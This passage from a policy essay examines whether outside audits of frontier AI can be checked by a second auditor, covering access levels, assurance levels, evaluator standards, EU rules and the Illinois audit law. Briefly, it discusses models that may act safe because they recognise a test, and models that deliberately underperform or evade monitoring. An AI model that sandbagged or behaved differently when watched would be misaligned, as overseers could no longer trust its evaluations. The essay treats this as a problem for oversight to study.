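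### Is a disclosed redaction enough?

One reason to trust METR's conclusion is that its report is candid. METR opened it with a warning, published the range that nearly erases its finding, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also contradicted Anthropic's public account of the acceleration, using information that Anthropic could have redacted. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm what it already believed.

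Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argued against relying on such verdicts and set out a stricter standard in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that readers must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' answers. Publishing evidence also makes it easier to tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that the OpenAI report fell somewhat short of this standard because it omitted the team's prompts and code.

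Under Cotra's distinction, a redaction summary works well for simple facts but badly for the size and causes of the acceleration. If METR reports what the private August report contained, readers need only believe that METR read and described it honestly. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its own team did not fully agree, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Other experts with the same evidence might well have reached a different figure, and even an honest evaluator cannot remove that doubt by disclosing it.

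Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These objections have some force, but it is hard to say which way such conflicts of interest would bias this finding, because a doubling in the pace of progress was both a safety warning and good news for prospective buyers of the shares Anthropic planned to sell later that month.

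Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. As a less drastic check, Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to an evaluator that had no part in METR's work and let it publish its own estimate. Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, and would not have to reveal anything to its competitors.

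## Proposals and standards for outside access to frontier models

Anthropic alone decides whether a second evaluator sees the evidence behind METR's estimate. Since 2023, researchers and evaluators have proposed rules, to be set before an audit begins, for what outsiders should see, how much time they should have and what they may publish. Most of these proposals would help the first auditor more than a second one.

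### Structured access

Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private. Customers send queries through a chat window or, from a program, through an application programming interface (API). Toby Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, a controlled interaction that lets people use a system while preventing them from misusing or copying it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) applied the idea to safety research. It proposed a "research API" that would give trusted outsiders more access than customers get, but no more than their work requires.

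To find out what that work requires, they reviewed published studies and interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Eight said that developers revealed too little about the models they offered. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback, then learned after publication that this was probably wrong.

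Evaluators had fewer complaints because much of their work needs only queries. But a PhD student developing evaluations found that running enough queries for a statistically significant result could be expensive.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that a research API should identify the exact model a user is querying, show the probabilities behind the model's answers and allow fine-tuning. It should also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, and keep each version available after newer ones come out. Continued access to old versions matters most for a second check. If the May version of a model is still running in July, a second team can put its own questions to the system the first team tested, and a rate of 6% would count as evidence against the original 3%.

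The developer would still decide who was trusted enough to use the API. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends stable versions and structured access, but adds a research programme with an independent mediator. This could help critics the developer would prefer to keep out.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Anyone with a customer account can test a released model without special access. But companies' terms of service, which are meant to stop misuse, can also forbid safety tests such as trying to defeat a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues report that researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they run such tests or publish the results.

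One proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith under published rules, disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. A developer could offer much of this immediately by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for legal protection.

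Professional auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A company could sue an auditor whose critical report hurt its share price, and a small auditing firm might turn down the riskiest systems to avoid being sued. Brundage and colleagues want any protection to be narrow, so that either the developer or the auditor is still liable when harm occurs.

Unlike most of these proposals, a safe harbour helps critics whom the developer would never invite. They could rerun a published test on a released model and report a different figure. However, they would have only ordinary account access, and they could not be certain of protection in advance, because they might have to prove after a dispute began that their testing met the conditions.

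### Three levels of access

Evaluators who get special access often receive quite different forms of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels, partly to specify what counts as the "appropriate" access called for in an EU code of practice. Each level covers access to the model, information about it and the time available, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

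| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and control over whether filters are on | The probabilities behind each word, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | The model's internal activity, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, the sensitive topics in its training data, and brief statements about internal tests | A detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
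| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than customers get, and more time than many evaluators have had. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

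Seeing the probabilities at AL2 can make a result easier to replicate. Suppose an auditor asks n yes-or-no questions, and the model has a probability pᵢ of lying on question i. If a second team asks the same questions again, the variance of the measured rate is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

With 1,000 questions and a 3% chance of a lie on each, the measured rate would typically move by about half a percentage point between runs. Two teams that can read the probabilities would both get exactly 3% without repeating the test. If the model always lies on 30 of the questions and never on the rest, the rate wouldn't vary between runs, and the probabilities would add nothing. They also help less with long answers, where no single word determines whether the model has lied.

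The argument for white-box access is strongest when a model may be behaving well because it has noticed the test. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second team with AL1 access could repeat Apollo's tests and get the same low rate without learning whether it was genuine, since the model might recognise the second test as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity. Experiments on planted behaviours give this approach only mixed support, but more queries of the same kind are unlikely to resolve Apollo's concern.

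### Four levels of assurance

AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. AALs apply to audits of a whole company, because a public model's good behavior is weak evidence of how an internal model with fewer safeguards behaves.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
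|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
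| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Real assessments don't always fit the scheme. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic was similar to an AAL-2 audit in its length, documents and interviews, but METR did not test the unreleased models, and AAL-2 requires grey-box access to the main systems.

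At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, so the audit partly reproduces the company's figures. They also compare statistical patterns in the behaviour of the model they tested and the model the public uses, to check that the two are the same. A second auditor could use the same technique to find out whether a different result came from a change in the model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and measures in advance and document each step so that others can check their findings. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should then be able to reproduce the key steps, except for any technique unique to the first auditor, which could be the part that most needs checking. An oversight body could commission such repeats to inspect auditors. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the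 company independently.

These checks would all take place among professionals. The public would get a standardised summary, which the company could write itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disagreements between company and auditor over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. These rules would discourage companies from hiding evidence, but outside critics still could not recalculate any results.

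### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also written their own terms. In 2025, members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI systems. SecureBio, a member that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, describes how it applies these conditions.

Evaluators need enough access to assess the property they are testing, and SecureBio states in its public reports when it had too little. Developers may pay the costs of an assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest. Evaluators choose the methods and control the analysis and the writing. They also publish which model versions they tested, with what settings and for how long.

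Before publication, the developer can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details. The developer may not hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers if a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

Under these terms, a second auditor would have a good description of the original audit but no right to repeat it. The terms also don't necessarily reveal which assessments were never published. The AI Evaluator Forum cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as an early use of AEF-1, but a company could drop out of that pilot without readers learning that it had taken part.

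### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed an open letter on the terms. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask for at least five conditions:

1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
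2. Variety. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Protection from retaliation. This covers lawsuits, and also funding, so that evaluators don't lose their income after an unflattering report.
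5. Access. Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The second condition comes closest to providing a second check. If two organisations examine the same question inside the same company, each can judge whether the other's conclusion follows from the evidence. But a company could also assign cybersecurity to one organisation and biology to the other, in which case neither would check the other's work.

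The signatories would allow redaction only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. This is much narrower than OpenAI's right in August to remove anything non-public. But the rule might not have changed METR's November report. Anthropic could have argued that ways to speed up AI research are critical intellectual property, and the letter does not name anyone to judge such a claim. The time limit would prevent long delays in the redaction process but wouldn't require a company to restore the missing text later.

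### The exception for customers' data

The fifth condition exempts sensitive data that belong to a company's customers or other third parties. Read broadly, the exemption covers most records of how people use a model. An embedded evaluator could then measure how often the model lies in response to test questions, but not how often it lies to real users. The evaluator also could not check a company's claim that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests if the evidence is private conversations.

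The exception would most hinder investigations of harm. The signatories want evaluators to examine significant incidents, but the best evidence of what went wrong may be a customer's conversation. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, files the agents took would belong to a third party.

There are good reasons to protect these records, but a company could do so and still include them in an audit. It could run the evaluator's code on the conversations and release only totals, as OpenSAFELY does with patients' records. The evaluator would then have the real rate without reading anyone's messages, and a second evaluator could run the same code, though neither could examine individual incidents.

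### Security, staff time and the RUSI framework

Developers worry that outsiders with deep access could leak or steal what makes their models valuable. The probabilities that AL2 provides can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

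Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks. Companies can let evaluators analyse a model through an API or on site, so that the weights never leave the company, and can give them temporary accounts and log every action. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This last argument is weak, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which shows little about whether deeper access is worthwhile.

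The other objection is staff time, since someone has to set up the safeguards and supervise the evaluators, often just before a release. A model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the evaluators test a version the public never uses. Standard terms would save some negotiation, and a single liaison could handle requests. Deeper access can also shorten the work a little, since an evaluator who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer queries.

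The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match safeguards to these risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts from organisations including evaluators, AI companies and governments. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, and queries and evaluation results as among the least. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the paper describes them as indicative.

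The proposed controls include vetting evaluators, passwords that expire automatically, and protected hardware from which nobody can export the weights. Other controls could make an audit harder to check. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data, and if that included the model's answers, nobody could recount the 30 lies. The controls also prohibit logging data in ways that would help someone train a copy of the model. Saving 10,000 questions and answers could appear to break this rule, although a second auditor would need that file. The contract could avoid both problems by having the developer or a third party keep a sealed copy of the transcripts.

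Logging what evaluators do can also reveal their test questions to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that it is hard to trust an evaluation fully if the evaluators have no privacy. A developer that has read the questions could tune the next version of its model to them, and a second auditor could then no longer rely on the same questions. Security staff need to know who connected and what data they took out, but they don't usually need to read the questions.

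Hurel and colleagues also want everyone to use the same terms for access, and they adopt the labels AL1 to AL3, but their definitions differ from the original ones. Charnock and colleagues include the model's written reasoning and the developer's standing instructions in AL1, whereas the RUSI framework puts the full reasoning and those instructions in AL2. As with "white-box access", readers can't tell from the label alone what an auditor received.

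### Models that nobody else can run

Even if a report describes every question, setting and result, a second team cannot replicate the tests without access to the model. In 2026, for example, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. Its policy is to ask for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

A critic with a customer account can query only the released model, with its safeguards on. If that model refuses to answer a question about a virus, the critic can't tell whether it was unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. SecureBio also keeps some of its questions private so that it can detect a model that has learned only the known ones. A second team would therefore need SecureBio's cooperation as well as OpenAI's.

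Some models are available only to selected users. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security researchers more permissive versions of its models. Only other approved researchers can check findings made on these versions, however complete the published report is.

Audits of retired models are even harder to reproduce, because the first auditor can no longer access the model either. The main model in the Hugging Face attack is one such model.

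A developer could avoid much of this without selling old models forever. It could store the exact version that an auditor tested, along with its settings and filters, and run it again when a second auditor needed it. A dangerous model could run on the developer's own machines. Charnock and colleagues point out that keeping a model available also lets outsiders rerun tests themselves, so the developer cannot publish only its best runs. None of the proposals specifies how long a tested version should remain available. The five years that YODA gave the teams that published on Medtronic's data would be a reasonable precedent.

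### A few trusted evaluators or many researchers

These proposals differ on who should get access. Some would give deep access to a few evaluators whom developers trust, and others would give shallower access to many researchers.

The main arguments for limiting access to a few people concern security and skill. Each additional person who can read a model's internals could leak them, and few people know how to use that access well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, supports rigorous and secure outside assessments, but only where appropriate. Developers can also show a small group information they wouldn't give to hundreds of people, such as the private figures behind METR's assessment of Anthropic.

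But a small group of evaluators may share the same blind spots, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a large and varied pool of auditors, even though they favour deep access. A researcher with an ordinary account doesn't depend on a company's invitation. *AuditBench* also suggests that variety is valuable in itself, since better black-box tools helped its agent more than access to the models' internals did.

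*Model access for third-parties* adds that the gap between the models a company's employees can use and those outsiders can use may grow. If companies keep their best models to themselves, outside researchers will have to do safety work, including audits, using weaker ones.

The better choice for a second check depends on the claim. Many researchers with access to a stable version could test the 3% figure more thoroughly than one trusted team could, because they would try different questions and definitions. But they could not test claims about unreleased models or internal research, which require deep access for at least two teams independent of each other. The signatories of the embedded-evaluator letter seem to agree that one approach cannot replace the other, since they also call for broader access for independent researchers.

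Offering old model versions through an API and hosting embedded teams compete for a developer's staff time, but each additional embedded team takes more of it. Once an old version is available through an API, it can serve a hundred teams with little extra negotiation, while every embedded team needs passes, supervision and a contract.

### How these credentials differ from PhysioNet's

PhysioNet's staff set the conditions for access to MIMIC, and they have no stake in whether a critic confirms or refutes a study. With frontier models, the developer usually sets the conditions for testing its own product. Trusted Access for Cyber resembles credentialed access because applicants are vetted, but the developer being audited does the vetting.

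Someone who passes PhysioNet's checks and signs the agreement can normally download the records, but an evaluator that meets every term of AEF-1 has only shown that it is suitable and still needs the company's invitation. The accreditation that Brundage and colleagues propose would have the same limitation unless a law or a customer required the company to hire an accredited auditor. Even then, the company could choose which accredited auditor to hire, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

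PhysioNet can also refuse applicants, and its country restrictions exclude some researchers who have done nothing wrong. But if it rejects one critic of a MIMIC study, another can apply and download the same files, whereas a developer can refuse every critic of a particular finding without giving a reason. Security conditions like those in the RUSI framework could also exclude small universities that can't afford the required protections, even if their researchers are well qualified.

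The four steps PhysioNet describes do not include an appeal, so its advantage is not a better way of contesting refusals. Among the proposals for AI, Brundage and colleagues come closest to offering one, with rapid mediation when a company and an auditor disagree about access. That would help an auditor who already has a contract and wants to see another document, but not a second auditor whom the company never hired. The independent mediator that Mozilla recommends might help the second auditor if it could approve researchers over a developer's objection, as Yale's reviewers can with Johnson & Johnson's trials.

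## Access written into law in the EU and the United States

Yale's reviewers can approve a critic's data request over Johnson & Johnson's objection because the company agreed to let them. A law can require such access without a company's agreement. The European Union has passed one for large online platforms, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both laws help the first auditor, but only the EU law gives a second auditor a clear way to request the same evidence.

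### What Meta's voluntary studies showed

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let a group of academics study how its platforms affected voters. The academics took no payment from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could check drafts for breaches of privacy and other legal duties but could not block findings it disliked. However, Meta's own staff handled the raw data.

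Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's outside observer. He considered the research rigorous, but in *Science* in 2023 he described its independence as "by permission". Meta had allowed the studies, and its staff knew far better than the academics what data the company held.

In one of the studies, Guess and colleagues showed some consenting Facebook users the newest posts first for three months around the election, while a control group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and ranks posts. The users with the newest-first feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. A reader could easily have concluded that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

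In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues showed why that conclusion was unsafe. After the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper had not accounted for these changes, which reduced the misinformation the control group saw. The comparison was correct for those three months but a poor guide to how the algorithm behaved in an ordinary month.

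A reproduction would not have exposed this problem. A critic needed to know which version of the system the control group had used.

Other researchers can apply to re-analyse de-identified data from the studies through the Social Media Archive at the University of Michigan. They need approval from a research ethics board, and they may use the data only for research on elections or to check the original findings. This credentialed access allows reproduction but not replication, which would require Meta to alter its users' feeds again during another election.

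### Who can use Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services. One covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts. The other covers non-public data and is open only to "vetted researchers", who must use it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or how well platforms reduce those risks.

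The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for non-public data:

1. The platform publishes a catalogue of its data. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that it leaves out.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal. Each member of the team must belong to a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team also discloses its funding, explains why it needs the data and describes how it will protect them.
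3. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides within 80 working days, although it can take longer if it gives reasons. The decision belongs to the regulator in the country where the platform is established.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the dates when access begins and ends and the way the platform must provide it.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications because most of the largest platforms are established in Ireland. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply first to the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it to Ireland. The Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish.

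This is credentialed access, with a public authority checking the credentials. A platform cannot reject researchers for earlier work it dislikes. But a commercial auditing firm would probably not qualify, since it is not a research organisation and sells its services.

### Objections on security and trade-secret grounds

The DSA gives a platform 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request. The platform may do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

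When a platform cites security or trade secrets, the regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce it. The European Commission adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for instance by adding security requirements, and should not lead to automatic refusal. An AI developer that negotiates access privately can refuse it altogether over the same concerns.

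A platform that loses can request mediation within five working days. The platform pays all the costs, and the regulator may decline to take part. Either side can also go to court. The parties have up to 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last another 40. If a platform used every stage and each took as long as the rules allow, a researcher could wait almost eight months from applying to the end of mediation, which could delay an election audit until after the next election.

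### What a second team could obtain

When a regulator approves a request, it publishes an overview that names the platform, describes the data and gives the conditions of access. A critic can therefore see what the first team received and request the same data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers who have never seen a platform's data may not know enough to specify what they need, a problem the overviews partly solve. As a remedy, the paper proposes a minimum list of data that every platform must provide, because the delegated act does not settle which categories are compulsory.

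Platforms must also supply documentation such as codebooks, which explain what each variable means, and changelogs, which record changes. Under the delegated act, researchers can request changelogs of content moderation systems, so someone studying an election now could ask for a record of emergency changes like those Meta made in 2020.

The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure research environment. Its operator must give each user an individual identity, provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs of access for as long as necessary to "verify and audit all processing operations". These logs could help an investigator check whether someone misused the data. But the operator does not have to publish them, so unlike OpenSAFELY's public log, they do not show outsiders which analyses a team ran.

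The conditions for an application do not mention reproduction, so a critic who wanted to reproduce a study would have to present the attempt as a study of systemic risk. That seems possible when the original study was one. Timing could cause more trouble, because a reasoned request must specify when the first team's access ends but need not specify how long the platform must preserve the same extract for anyone else. If users delete posts in the meantime, a second team with identical permission could receive different data.

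Peer review is also difficult because, as Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) point out in *If at first you don’t succeed*, a contract will limit access to the research team, so a journal's reviewers cannot see the data. The paper suggests new forms of peer review for highly sensitive research. A team could also name a checker from another university in its original application, so that the checker already has permission when the results are ready.

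### Requests, refusals and a fine

The procedure is demanding, as Goanta and Iamnitchi found when they sought TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria.

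The Irish regulator found that the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames, or shown that it could meet the security requirements. The team also failed to prove that its members were eligible researchers. All of them were employed full-time by Dutch universities, but their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) had predicted that the first applications would go slowly because researchers, regulators and platforms would have different expectations.

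Goanta and Iamnitchi had written their application as if for a research grant, and they do not blame the regulator. They concluded that a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff need to help from the start. This is reasonable when the data could expose millions of people, but it means a second team needs almost as much institutional support as the first, even if it only wants to rerun a published analysis.

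The procedure has produced too little access so far to show how often a second team would obtain it. On 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish process, still described the Irish regulator's first reasoned request as expected soon.

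Researchers have more experience with public data, which platforms have had to provide since 2023 and which researchers request directly from the platform. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Platforms have justified refusals by interpreting "systemic risks" narrowly. The data they provide can also differ from what ordinary users see.

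If a platform's research interface leaves out certain kinds of posts, a second audit team that uses it could reach the same wrong result as the first. A better check would be to collect posts directly from the site (scraping) and compare them with what the interface returns.

The EU's first fine under the DSA should make such checks easier. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) reports that X must pay €120 million for three breaches, including failing to give researchers access to public data. The Commission found that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit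 a compliance plan.

### The EU's code of practice for AI

Article 40 does not cover AI developers as such. The EU regulates their most capable models through the AI Act. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators.

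Under that chapter, developers test a model for systemic risks themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should have appropriate access, enough computing power and enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time. Beyond that, the code largely leaves developers to judge what is "appropriate", which is the reason for the proposed levels AL1 to AL3.

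The code is more specific about access after a model's release. Developers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They should also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants and promise a legal safe harbour to evaluators who test in good faith.

These terms could help a second auditor more than anything in the US measures, because two evaluators could test the same version of a model with its safeguards off. But the developer still decides who meets its criteria, whereas the Irish regulator makes that decision for TikTok. The code also does not entitle the second evaluator to the first one's questions and transcripts, so it supports replication better than reproduction.

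The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also run its own evaluation. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when the documents a developer supplied are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

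The Office can therefore act as a second auditor that the developer cannot refuse. If an evaluator reported that a model lies in 3% of cases, the Office could run its own tests on the model. However, the Office must protect trade secrets, and Article 92 does not require it to publish what it finds. An outside critic has no right to request such an evaluation or to see the evidence.

### Illinois: an annual audit behind closed doors

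Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and the audits begin in January 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

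Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Once a year it hires a third party to check whether it has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

The audit is about compliance, so the auditor does not have to test a model. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for deception, and the developer reports a deception rate of 3%. The auditor would check whether the developer did what it promised, but could do so without querying the model. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns about scope for this reason. It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, which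 was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Access to documents is broad. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can make the auditor read the material on its premises, and can restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". This is how much each party can see:

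| | Auditor | Attorney General and state emergency agency | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal evidence | Whatever is reasonably necessary, possibly only on site | No right to it in the audit rules | None |
| The audit report | Writes it | A copy with redactions | A summary and a copy with redactions, within 30 days |
| The auditor's notes and working papers | Whatever the company's security rules allow | Only if the papers reach them | None, since papers in the state's hands are exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

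The limits on copying and note-taking could hinder a second check more than the redactions. If a developer forbids both, an AI auditor may have hardly any working papers for an inspector to read, and may struggle to explain its own findings a year later.

The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. Unlike METR's policy on redactions, the Illinois audit rules do not require the auditor to say whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions, and they do not name anyone to settle a dispute about a redaction. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and the audit rules do not entitle them to an unredacted one. The legislature seems to have expected officials to hold unredacted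 reports occasionally, because another provision exempts those reports from public requests.

The audit rules do not guarantee that a second auditor could obtain the same evidence. Only the firm the developer hires has access, so a critic could not obtain it. A new firm hired the following year would have the same right of access but would be auditing a different year. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and must keep redacted information for five years. The rules do not require it to preserve everything the auditor read, and they do not say whether an auditor may see the previous auditor's papers.

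The act requires the report to describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so a second team would at least know what to ask for if a court or regulator allowed it to request that information. Summaries of the developer's risk assessments must also be machine-readable to make the developer's claims easier to verify, but they still leave out detail from the full assessments.

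Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. These sums are small for companies of this size. The publicity from a bad report may matter more, so the redaction rules are important to how well the law works.

### California and Virginia: deciding who may audit

Two other states have started by regulating auditors. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, summarises the two states' 2026 laws in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

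California passed two laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the law's term for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

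As the coalition describes them, none of these laws gives a second auditor access to a developer's evidence. California's working groups could still include such access in their standards, for example by requiring auditors to keep working papers for inspection. Registration could indirectly improve second checks of audits, because a state that can remove a careless firm from the register has a reason to examine the firm's work.

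A register could also discourage critics. Much of the best outside testing comes from academics and hobbyists whom nobody has hired. If California defines an audit broadly enough to cover their work, they would have to register before publishing a competing figure. Limiting the definition to audits done for a client would avoid this.

### The White House accord

The main commitment to outside audits at the federal level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and has a board committee receive the reports.

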